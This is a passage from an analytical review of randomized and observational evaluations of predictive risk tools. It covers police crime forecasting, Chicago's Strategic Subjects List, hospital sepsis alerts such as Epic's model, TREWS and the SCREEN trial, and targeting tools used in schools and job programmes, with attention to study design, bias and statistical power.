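Both kinds of tool leave more choice about how to respond than a bail score does. A judge who sees a bail score chooses from a short list of release conditions, while an officer who sees a marked square on a map can park there, question passers-by, look for truants or drive past. A study of predictive policing therefore tests the forecast and the police response together, unless its designers separate them.

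### Patrols in predicted places

In 2015 the Philadelphia police tested different responses to forecasts from HunchLab, a commercial program that predicted crime from past incidents, the time of day and features such as nearby schools and bus stops. In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. For each eight-hour shift, the software picked three squares per district, each about the size of a city block. In the first group, officers heard about the squares at roll call. Districts in the second group also had a marked car that did little except patrol the squares, and those in the third had an unmarked car instead. The fourth group policed as usual, without the software. The experiment covered property crime for three months and then, after the districts were randomly reassigned, violent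 crime for another three.

With marked cars, property crime in and around the predicted squares was 31 percent lower than in the comparison districts, but the 95 percent interval runs from 73 percent lower to 78 percent higher. The five comparison districts had only 68 property crimes in these areas over the three months, so a 31 percent fall would be about 21 crimes. On about 40 percent of days, a comparison district had no property crime during the shift, so there was nothing to predict. Unmarked cars and roll-call briefings made no apparent difference to property crime. Violent crime was somewhat higher with marked cars, but that difference could easily be due to chance too.

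An experiment in Pittsburgh gives better evidence that patrols reduce crime. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) divided each of the city's six police zones in half. For a year, officers received the predicted hot spots for only one half of their zone, and the halves switched every week. Serious violent crime was 25.3 percent lower in the hot spots officers were told about than in those the researchers withheld, a difference of 24 crimes. Only foot patrols had a statistically significant effect.

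### Testing the forecast itself

Neither experiment shows that a forecast is worth buying. Both compare extra patrols in predicted places with ordinary policing, and there was already good evidence that extra patrols reduce crime in high-crime places. The results might have been much the same if an experienced sergeant had picked the squares.

A simple formula shows what the forecast contributes:

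**crimes prevented = crimes that would have happened in the patrolled places × share that patrols prevent**

Suppose officers have time to patrol 20 map squares. Without patrols, 40 burglaries a month would happen in the 20 squares with the most crimes last year, and 44 would happen in the 20 squares the software picks. If patrols prevent a quarter of burglaries, officers would prevent 10 a month by using last year's counts and 11 by using the software. A trial comparing the software plus patrols with no patrols would find 11 fewer burglaries a month, but only one of those would be due to using the software instead of the counts.

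To test the forecast, a police force has to give both groups the same patrol hours and tactics and randomize only which map they use. The comparison map should also be good. In Pittsburgh, half the hot spots came from a neural network that looked for temporary flare-ups, and half from a 12-month average of serious violent crimes in each square. The published percentages imply that the squares chosen by the simple average accounted for 19 of the 24 crimes prevented.

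### Shreveport

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, came close to running the right comparison in 2012. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), written by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood for the research organization RAND, describes the experiment as the first published randomized trial of predictive policing. The department grouped six districts by crime level and drew lots to choose three that would get maps of the blocks where a statistical model put the chance of a property crime in the next month at 40 percent or more. The other three used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both sets of districts had overtime money to send extra officers to the places on their maps.

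Over seven months, property crime fell in both groups compared with the same months of the previous year, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a fall only if it was about 30 percent or more.

The two groups differed in more than their maps. The monthly meetings at which commanders were supposed to agree on tactics never took place. Two of the forecast districts shared a command, which put in 4,062 officer-hours. Its officers stopped people for minor violations and asked them about local property crime. The third district put in 1,172 hours and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Total hours fell by almost two-thirds between August and September, as staff went on leave or lost interest.

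In the first four months, property crime in the two districts that made the greater effort was 35 percent lower than in their comparison districts. More intensive policing may have caused the difference, but RAND cautions that the result comes from one of many exploratory tests and that gaps this large had appeared between the two groups in earlier years.

The forecasts may have added little. The predicted blocks hardly changed from month to month, and some officers who received new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were.

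### Los Angeles and Kent

A trial in Los Angeles dealt with uneven patrols by randomizing days instead of districts. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, used a model borrowed from research on earthquake aftershocks:

**expected crimes per day in a square = background rate + a boost from each past crime there, which fades with time**

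For example, a square might have a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day. A burglary there could add another 0.02 at first, doubling the risk, and only about 0.005 a week later. (These numbers are invented; the model estimates its own from the past year's crimes.)

The trial covered 510 days across three police divisions. Each day, a crime analyst and the algorithm separately marked 20 squares per shift on a map, each square 150 metres on a side. A random draw then decided which map officers would get. The maps looked alike, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. They were told to "get in the box" when they had time and to use their own judgement once there.

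The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars better than the analyst did. In one division, Mohler and colleagues tested each map on days when officers were using the other one, so that patrols wouldn't distort the result. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7 percent of these crimes and the analyst's 2.1 percent. In Kent, England, the algorithm captured 9.8 percent of crimes in one area and 6.8 percent in another, while an analyst captured 6.8 percent and 4.0 percent. Officers in Kent never saw the forecasts, so that part of the study tested only how accurate the forecasts were.

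The algorithm may have done better partly because the analysts' predictions were weak. The Los Angeles analysts tended to pick places where crimes had happened in the last few days. In one division, 3 percent of an analyst's squares were on the map again 30 days later, compared with 62 percent of the algorithm's. A simple count of the past year's crimes might have done nearly as well as the algorithm, but the trial didn't include one.

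In the study's main result, patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by 7.4 percent, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. The difference between the two does not appear to be statistically significant. The estimate for the analysts' maps was a 3.5 percent reduction, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.4 for the difference. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom worked on the study, later acknowledged in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the data are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm reduced crime more. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's website on what works in criminal justice, nevertheless describes the difference as statistically significant.

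A more basic problem with the 7.4 percent figure is that it compares days when officers spent more time in the squares with days when they spent less, and nobody randomized the patrol time. Officers went to the squares when they weren't answering calls, so quiet days would tend to have more patrol time even if the patrols prevented nothing.

The random draw allows a simpler comparison, between all the days with the algorithm's map and all the days with an analyst's. The crime totals in the paper give these averages:

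| Division | Target crimes per day, algorithm's map | Target crimes per day, analyst's map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Overall, crime was about 1 percent lower on the algorithm's days, with a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points. The algorithm could have a modest advantage, but the trial didn't demonstrate one.

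Mohler and Brantingham founded PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing software, and the paper discloses that five of its seven authors held stock in the company. The design made it hard to favour the algorithm during the trial, because the draw came after both maps were finished, but the researchers could still choose to emphasize the analysis that favoured it.

Brantingham and colleagues also found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested between days when the algorithm marked the squares and days when analysts did. That is some reassurance that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts in this respect. But because officers had marked squares to visit on all of these days, the comparison doesn't show whether sending them to marked squares affected who got arrested.

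### Chicago's list of people

In March 2013 the Chicago police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List of those thought to be at highest risk of involvement in gun violence. The model behind the list used arrest records to predict who would be killed. For each person, it counted the homicide victims who had earlier been arrested with that person, and those one step removed, who had been arrested with one of the person's fellow arrestees.

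*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) reports that headquarters sent the names to district commanders with almost no guidance on how to use them. Most commanders told officers to contact the people on the list, or to do so if they happened to notice them. The researchers observed 48 presentations by commanders at police management meetings, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of them. Only one of the 22 districts had a formal response, in which the commander and someone from a non-profit group visited people to warn them that they were in danger.

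The department was unwilling to choose people for the list at random. But police staff had left off some people with high scores, and some districts had filled their quotas with people who had lower ones, so Saunders and colleagues could instead compare people on the list with similar people who were not. They built a weighted comparison group with similar ages, arrest histories and social connections from 17,754 other people with links to homicide victims, and followed both groups for a year.

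| Outcome | Odds for people on the list, relative to similar people | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murdered | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Shot | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |

The list had no detectable effect on whether people were shot or killed. People on the list had higher odds of being arrested for a shooting than the matched group, but this finding is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group. Police told the researchers that they searched the list for suspects after shootings, so it may have helped solve cases. But the staff who picked the names may also have known who was most dangerous, and those people might have been arrested without the list. The researchers doubt that the list provoked more shootings, though they knew the date of the shooting in only five of the nine cases.

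Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on the list, so even a perfect response could not have prevented many deaths among the people the model was meant to protect. We can't tell from the evaluation whether a better-planned response would have saved those three. But it shows that police can easily come to treat a list of likely victims as a list of suspects when nobody decides in advance how to use it.

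### What happened to the programmes

These evaluations seem to have had little influence on whether police kept using the tools. By the time the Chicago study appeared, the model was in its fourth version. According to its developers, 29 percent of the 400 highest-ranked people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a far better forecast than the first version's, but it doesn't show whether the police made better use of the names. In Shreveport, analysts made the maps by hand, which was too much work to sustain beyond about six months. HunchLab's developer sold it in 2018, two years before the Philadelphia results came out, and the buyer renamed it.

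Los Angeles is the most likely exception. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a July 2026 review from the R Street Institute, reports that the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime, and that the department dropped it in 2020. The department had already closed LASER, a programme that focused on people, in 2019. The inspector general's finding may have influenced the decision to drop PredPol, but the finding was a lack of evidence, even though the department had taken part in a 510-day randomized trial.

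The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that the fewer white residents an area had, the more likely PredPol was to predict crime there. A deputy police chief in Elgin, whose department had stopped using the software, likened it to "policing bias-by-proxy".

R Street Institute also cites a 2023 check of about 23,600 predictions that PredPol's renamed successor made for Plainfield, New Jersey, which found that the predictions almost never matched a reported crime. This is weaker evidence against the software than it sounds, because judging the software requires comparing its hit rate with that of another map. In the Los Angeles accuracy test, only about 1 in 100 of the algorithm's squares contained a target crime during the shift, yet the algorithm did twice as well as the analyst. A low hit rate is still a good reason not to expect much from each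 patrol.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how a crime-forecasting tool affects outcomes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compares PredPol with hot-spot mapping in Baltimore, but only in a simulation. *The relationship between crime information centers and crime* (2025) examines the outcomes of centres that gather information for police, not of forecasting tools. Piza (2026), in *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology*, describes the early evidence on such centres as encouraging with respect to serious violence, though it comes from only a few cities.

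One speaker at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) called for more randomized trials of place-based forecasts. A police force that still uses such software could run a trial by switching at random between the software's map and a count of last year's crimes, while keeping the officers and patrol hours the same. Crime is rare enough in the map's small squares that several forces would probably have to pool their results.

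## Warning systems in hospitals

Medicine has a stronger tradition of randomized trials than any other field that uses risk tools, so hospitals are a good place to see whether that tradition is enough to get the tools tested. The most studied example is the sepsis alert, which monitors a patient's electronic record and warns a nurse or doctor when the risk of sepsis looks high. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million US adults develop it each year and about 270,000 of them die, according to Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*. Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they start, but early signs such as fast breathing and confusion are also common in hospital patients who don't have sepsis.

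### A model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, an independent study published in 2021, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had the condition, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review. In 1,000 stays, the model would catch about 23 cases of sepsis, miss 47, and flag about 160 patients who didn't have it.

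Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

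More seriously, the model may mostly have flagged patients whose doctors were already worried, and an alert can't change a decision a doctor has already made. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model's accuracy was 87 percent overall, 63 percent before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53 percent before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures appear to be AUCs, in which case 53 percent is close to guessing. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which would help explain the drop.

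Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the first version at every site. But at the threshold they tested, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version saves lives, and they call for research on that question.

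### Quick and slow responses at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a much better reputation. In a study of five hospitals where TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a doctor or nurse within three hours had a lower death rate than the rest. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 3.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of 18.7 percent.

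The study compares quick responses to a TREWS alert with slow ones. TREWS had flagged every patient in the comparison, so the study can't show what would have happened without the alert. Scientific American's headline nevertheless credits the algorithm with reducing deaths.

It may not even show that quick responses helped. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which might leave alerts waiting and also give worse care in other ways. Here is an invented case in which confirming an alert makes no difference to anyone:

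| Shift | Patients flagged | Confirmed within three hours | Death rate, whether or not anyone confirms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet | 500 | 400 | 12% |
| Busy | 500 | 200 | 20% |

Of the 600 patients with quick confirmation, 88 die, or 14.7 percent. Of the other 400, 72 die, or 18 percent. The gap of 3.3 percentage points matches the published result and comes entirely from how busy the shifts were.

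The researchers tried to adjust for as many such factors as they could. The bias could also make quick responses seem less useful than they are, because staff may respond fastest to the patients who look sickest. Still, hospital records describe the patient much better than they describe how busy the staff were. Hiding the alerts for a random set of wards or patients would have given more convincing evidence.

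Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded the company that sells TREWS. This is another reason to want a trial run by someone else, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

### Before and after

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) does compare care with and without a tool, COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis in the next four hours. The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments in San Diego, during the 705 days before nurses started to receive alerts and the 145 days after. The death rate after the launch was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95 percent interval 0.3 to 3.5), which means about 22 extra survivors among the 1,152 patients treated in that period.

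The death rate fell by 0.8 points, from 10.3 percent before the launch to 9.5 percent after it. More than half of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical model's prediction that the rate would have risen to 11.4 percent without the tool. Some rise is plausible, since the tool launched in December and patients with sepsis do worse in winter, but the study had no emergency department without COMPOSER to check the prediction against. The fall was statistically significant at one of the two hospitals and not at the other.

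Sepsis alerts can also distort before-and-after studies by adding mild cases to the count, as *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 1,000 cases of sepsis a year and 100 of the patients die. An alert then leads doctors to diagnose 200 more people, who are less ill, and four of them die, as they would have without the alert. The alert has saved nobody, but the death rate falls from 10 percent to 8.7 percent.

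This could have happened in San Diego. The departments recorded about 7.2 cases of sepsis a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 a day after, though winter infections could explain the increase. Patients were about equally ill in both periods on the usual scores, which is somewhat reassuring.

Counting deaths among all patients avoids the problem of mild cases. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports this count for an Epic model in one health system, using 101,138 encounters. After clinicians began to see the model's output, 1.21 percent of patients died, compared with 1.82 percent expected without it. There were also fewer long stays and less antibiotic use than expected.

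The one-third reduction in deaths from all causes is too large to be a believable effect of a sepsis alert. Sepsis contributes to only about a third of US hospital deaths, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. The period with the model also lasted only four months, from late August to late December 2024, and included about 111 encounters a day, compared with 195 a day before. The two periods therefore probably covered different mixes of patients, and the study's statistical model may not have fully corrected for this.

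*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which emergency department sepsis alerts were associated with 19 percent lower mortality. If many of the studies share a bias towards lower mortality, pooling them doesn't remove it.

### Small randomized trials

Several small trials have randomized sepsis alerts, with mixed results. Arabi and colleagues describe two in intensive care, with 442 and 417 patients, that found no benefit. A third, with 142 patients, isolated the effect of a machine-learning algorithm by comparing an ordinary electronic alert with the same alert plus the algorithm. Hospital mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower with the algorithm, but a trial that small can detect only a very large effect, so its estimate is probably much too high.

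The first Epic model did surprisingly well in a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one hospital. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that with the alert, the median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours rather than 3.0, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital rather than 22.5. Liu and colleagues' point that a weak predictor could still improve outcomes may apply here. But the alert also went to a pharmacist, so the trial can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of having a pharmacist follow up on the antibiotics.

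### The SCREEN trial

The largest of these trials, SCREEN, used no machine learning at all. It ran in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021, and JAMA published the results in 2025. The software gave a patient one point for each of three signs:

- systolic blood pressure of 100 or less
- 22 or more breaths a minute
- any reduction in alertness, on a standard scale

Two points within 12 hours triggered an alert. A nurse could work this out without a computer.

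At first the software ran silently on all 45 wards, recording alerts that nobody was meant to see. Every two months, it began showing alerts to staff on five more randomly chosen wards, until staff on every ward could see them. The pandemic made two of these periods longer. Researchers call this staggered design a stepped-wedge trial. The silent alerts let the trial's researchers identify similar patients on wards where staff couldn't see the alerts.

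Critical Care Reviews, which summarizes the results for 60,055 patients, reports a 15 percent lower risk of dying in hospital within 90 days, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 23 percent. The raw figures look quite different:

| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted change with alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 15% lower risk |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 14% lower risk |
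| Emergency call for a collapsed patient | 1.0% | 0.6% | 24% higher odds |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 20% higher odds |
| *C. difficile*, a gut infection linked to antibiotics | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% higher odds |

The raw death rates are almost equal because of when patients were admitted. Wards only switched from hidden alerts to visible ones, so patients with visible alerts came later on average, and more of them came during the worst of the pandemic. About 12 percent of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5 percent of patients with hidden alerts. If the later patients were sicker, an equal death rate would be a good result. The adjusted figure accounts for when each patient was admitted.

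That reasoning is sound, and the alerts probably did save lives. But the estimate of 15 percent depends on how well the statistical model handled a pandemic that hit different wards at different times, so it is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

The side effects are also hard to interpret. The increase in *C. difficile* could mean that the alerts led doctors to give unnecessary antibiotics, but new infections with drug-resistant bacteria fell. The increase in emergency calls may not reflect more cardiac arrests, according to *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, a summary of the trial. But the kidney result is based on more than 2,000 patients and deserves a follow-up. A study that measured only how quickly patients got treatment would have missed these effects.

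It is also unclear whether predicting sepsis contributed much to the benefit. Doctors judged that only about a third of the alerts were for sepsis, and deaths fell among patients with and without a documented infection. In the 12 hours after an alert, staff ordered more fluids and blood tests, but not significantly more antibiotics. Perhaps the alerts mainly got doctors to see very ill patients sooner. Staff on wards with visible alerts also received training, and managers received feedback on response times every two weeks. Another hospital that bought a more accurate model but left out the training and feedback might benefit less.

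### Fifty-four trials of medical AI

Sepsis might be an unusually hard case. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomized trials of AI used with real patients, from software that spots growths during a colonoscopy to chatbots that help people stop smoking. The review doesn't count fixed rules as AI, so SCREEN wouldn't qualify. Forty trials (74.1 percent) pointed to a benefit, nine were neutral, four were mixed and one was negative.

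The review groups risk tools with other predictive and decision-support tools. It reports that 10 of 14 trials of these tools were positive in one place and 11 of 15 in another. Both counts may be too high, because the review describes 15 such trials individually and only eight or nine of the descriptions seem clearly positive.

Most of the successes were in process measures, which record what staff did, rather than patient outcomes, which record what happened to the patient. Among the clearly positive trials in this group, one measured deaths as its main result. It found 38 percent lower odds of death within 30 days among 6,848 pneumonia patients, but the review rates its risk of bias as high. Others measured how often doctors talked with patients about serious illness, how long therapists spent on paperwork, or how well trainee surgeons performed.

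A process measure is useful when there is good evidence that the process helps patients. Faster antibiotics for sepsis are a reasonable example, but the size of the change also matters. In a Thai trial covered by the review of internal medicine, an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60 to 68 percent. The median wait fell from 50 minutes to 46, a difference unlikely to save many lives.

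In some trials that measure both process and outcome, the process improves but the outcome doesn't. One asthma tool in Ceccarelli and colleagues' review cut the time doctors spent reading a patient's chart from 11.3 minutes to 3.5, with no significant change in asthma attacks. Another tool found 4.6 times as many diagnoses missing from patients' records as usual practice did, without significantly improving the quality of later care. Saving doctors' time is useful, but it doesn't show that patients are healthier.

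The 74.1 percent is also a poor guide to how often such tools work, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results. If 100 hospitals each ran a small trial of a useless alert, about two or three would find a statistically significant benefit by luck. If those hospitals published their results and most of the others didn't, the tool would look promising to a reviewer. Ceccarelli and colleagues included only trials in English, and because they didn't pool the results, they couldn't use the usual statistical checks for missing studies.

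The 15 predictive trials show a weak hint of this problem. Large trials are harder to leave unpublished, and two of the five with more than 5,000 patients or interactions were clearly positive, compared with six of the ten smaller ones. There are far too few trials to prove anything, and the smaller ones also tested different kinds of tools.

### Alert fatigue

Staff who get too many false alarms start ignoring alarms, which is called alert fatigue. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Ceccarelli and colleagues found that neutral and mixed results were common where a tool interrupted clinicians with an alert or gave them an extra score to consider. Clinicians accepted only 22 percent of the alerts about missing diagnoses. In Denmark, software that analyzed emergency calls could detect many cardiac arrests, but dispatchers often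 disregarded it and did not get significantly better at recognizing cardiac arrests.

Ceccarelli and colleagues conclude that tools work better when hospitals build them into existing routines, but acknowledge that no trial in the review tested this directly. SCREEN is a partial counterexample, because its alerts appeared on doctors' screens and reappeared until someone from the patient's team answered. Doctors acknowledged 72 percent of them. COMPOSER also used pop-ups, and nurses left only about 6 percent unanswered.

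The number of alerts may matter more than whether they interrupt staff. COMPOSER sent each nurse fewer than two a month. Feedback to managers may also matter. In SCREEN, managers could see which wards weren't responding to alerts. A hospital could test these explanations by randomizing the alert threshold or whether managers get this feedback, which would be easier than testing a new tool.

### What hospitals have that courts don't

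SCREEN relied heavily on existing record systems and research procedures. The five hospitals shared one record system, which already held patients' vital signs and recorded deaths. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers registered it before it began. They published their protocol and a separate *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial* before the results. Few courts or local governments have similar systems and procedures. Dane County needed a university research group to run its trial, and following cases to their end took years, whereas SCREEN counted deaths within 90 days.

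Yet the existence of these testing methods doesn't ensure that anyone uses them. Only three of the 1,357 AI devices cleared in the US had a trial with a patient-centred main outcome, partly because clearance rules rarely require one. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts examined the effects of using them. Wong and colleagues report that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without even validating them locally.

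Testing whether an alert reduces deaths takes a very large number of patients. SCREEN needed an estimated 65,250 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 3.13 to 2.46 percent, which is a large effect for an alert. A single hospital can't easily enroll that many, but the hospitals that use Epic's software could do so together. Many of them have already replaced Epic's first sepsis model with the more accurate second one. If they had switched ward by ward in random order, they might now know whether the second model saves more lives. More than 100 organizations were still using the first model in August 2025, so some could still switch this way.

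## Tools that choose who gets extra help

Agencies use some risk tools to choose who gets extra help, such as tutoring, job training or visits from a nurse. A wrong choice rarely harms the person chosen, but it wastes a place that someone else could have used. Agencies usually try to avoid this waste by giving the places to the people at highest risk, though those people aren't always the ones who gain most from the help.

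Suppose a hospital has nurses phone patients after they go home, but can offer the calls to only 100 of 200 patients. Half of the patients have a 60 percent chance of returning to hospital within a month, which the calls lower to 50 percent. The other half have a 30 percent chance, which the calls lower to 10 percent, perhaps because these patients mostly need someone to explain their pills. These risks and reductions come from a hypothetical example in *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020).

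| Who gets the 100 places | Readmissions, 60% group | Readmissions, 30% group | Total | Prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| The patients at highest risk | 50 | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| Patients drawn by lot | 55 | 20 | 75 | 15 |
| The patients who gain most | 60 | 10 | 70 | 20 |

The hospital knows everyone's risk exactly, and choosing by risk still does worse than drawing lots. A short formula shows why:

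**gain from help = risk without help × share of that risk the help removes**

A risk tool estimates only the first of these. If the calls cut everyone's risk by a third, the patients at highest risk would gain most and the tool would pick the right people. But in the example, the calls cut risk by a sixth in one group and by two-thirds in the other.

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health care organization, ran a programme like this at 21 hospitals in Northern California for patients whose predicted risk of death or readmission was at least 25 percent. An early analysis linked the programme to about 1,200 fewer readmissions a year, but it seemed to work somewhat less well for the patients at highest risk. Marafino and colleagues modelled records from before and after the programme started, and estimated that choosing patients by expected benefit could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions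 as choosing them by risk. The estimate is a good reason to run a trial, but I wouldn't count on a gain that large.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Over half of US public schools had an early warning system for dropout by 2015, according to a federal survey cited in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023). Wisconsin launched its system in 2012. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8 to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time, then labelled them low, moderate or high risk. The state advised schools to help high-risk pupils first but didn't require it.

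The tool predicted on-time graduation well. Among about 215,000 pupils with eighth-grade scores, nearly 97 percent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and under 70 percent of the high-risk group. Its AUC was 0.80, higher than the AUC of the PSA or the Colorado child protection tool.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped anyone with a regression discontinuity, comparing pupils just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk label. The cutoff was a predicted chance of graduating of roughly 75.5 percent. The high-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label, with a 95 percent interval from 2 points lower to 11.6 points higher. The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label, and that interval also includes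 zero.

Liu and colleagues describe these effects as "weak or null", but a gain of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The comparison had only 1,888 pupils close enough to the cutoff, too few to distinguish a gain of that size from no gain.

Like any comparison at a cutoff, this one can't show the effect of the whole system. It also can't show how the label affects a pupil with a 30 percent chance of graduating, who may need much more than a meeting with a counsellor.

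Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether schools need individual scores at all. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts, and within a school, facts about individual pupils, such as test scores, added little to the prediction. They argue that the state could do just as well by directing help to pupils in struggling schools and districts, which Perdomo told The Markup (2023) would be "much more actionable". They assume that help works equally well for every pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. That may be wrong, for the same reason that the hospital's phone calls might not work equally well for every patient. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City.

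Among pupils who really had an 80 percent chance of graduating, individual scores averaged around 35 percent for white pupils and around 60 percent for other pupils. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached these white pupils before other pupils who were just as likely to graduate.

### A trial in 73 high schools

Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (*Getting students on track for graduation*, 2017) randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states either to start using an early warning system (37 schools) or to wait a year (36 schools). The trial covered 37,671 students in their first or second year of high school.

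| Result after one year | Schools with the system | Schools without it | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed at least 10% of school time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed a course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Low grade average | 17% | 19% | No |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

The first two results are encouraging, but their cause is unclear. Schools with the system were more likely to have a team responsible for at-risk students, but they didn't review data more often or offer more kinds of help. *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, a summary from REL Midwest, the research centre that published the study, reports that only two schools carried out the full programme at a moderate or high level and that eight gave up during the year.

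Absence and course failure are also the warning signs staff were watching. A teacher who knows that a failing grade will put a student on a list might help the student, or might give a passing grade instead. The share of students short of credits didn't change, so I'm less confident that the fall in course failures brought many students closer to graduating. The trial ended too early to measure graduation. A similar trial in 41 schools lasted two years and reached similar conclusions, according to Perdomo and colleagues.

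Liu and colleagues report that advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University. Students got the advising as well as the predictions, so the gain may have come mostly from the advising.

### Predicting which programme will help

Job centres have gone further than schools in trying to predict who gains from help. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of system. Profiling systems are the usual kind of risk tool and predict how someone will do without help. Targeting systems predict how the same person would do in each available programme.

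Switzerland tested a targeting system in 2005. For each jobseeker, it predicted how many of the next 12 months the person would spend in stable work after each type of programme. In one example, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 after a computer course and 2.7 after a course in job searching. Earlier research had found that Swiss caseworkers chose programmes no better than a random draw would, which left plenty of room for improvement.

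Behncke and colleagues randomly gave about half of 283 caseworkers access to the predictions. They had already left out caseworkers who said they didn't want to take part. Even so, the caseworkers with access looked up predictions for only 37 percent of their jobseekers, and 15 percent of these caseworkers never looked at any. Their choices matched the system's top recommendation for 12 percent of jobseekers, the same share as in the comparison group, where caseworkers couldn't see the recommendations.

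The caseworkers disagreed with the system most of the time, and its predictions didn't change their minds. Behncke and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers trusted their own experience more, or feared that a national version would take away their freedom to decide. Many also had other aims. Only about a quarter of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal was to get low-skilled clients back to work quickly, although the law gives that goal the most weight.

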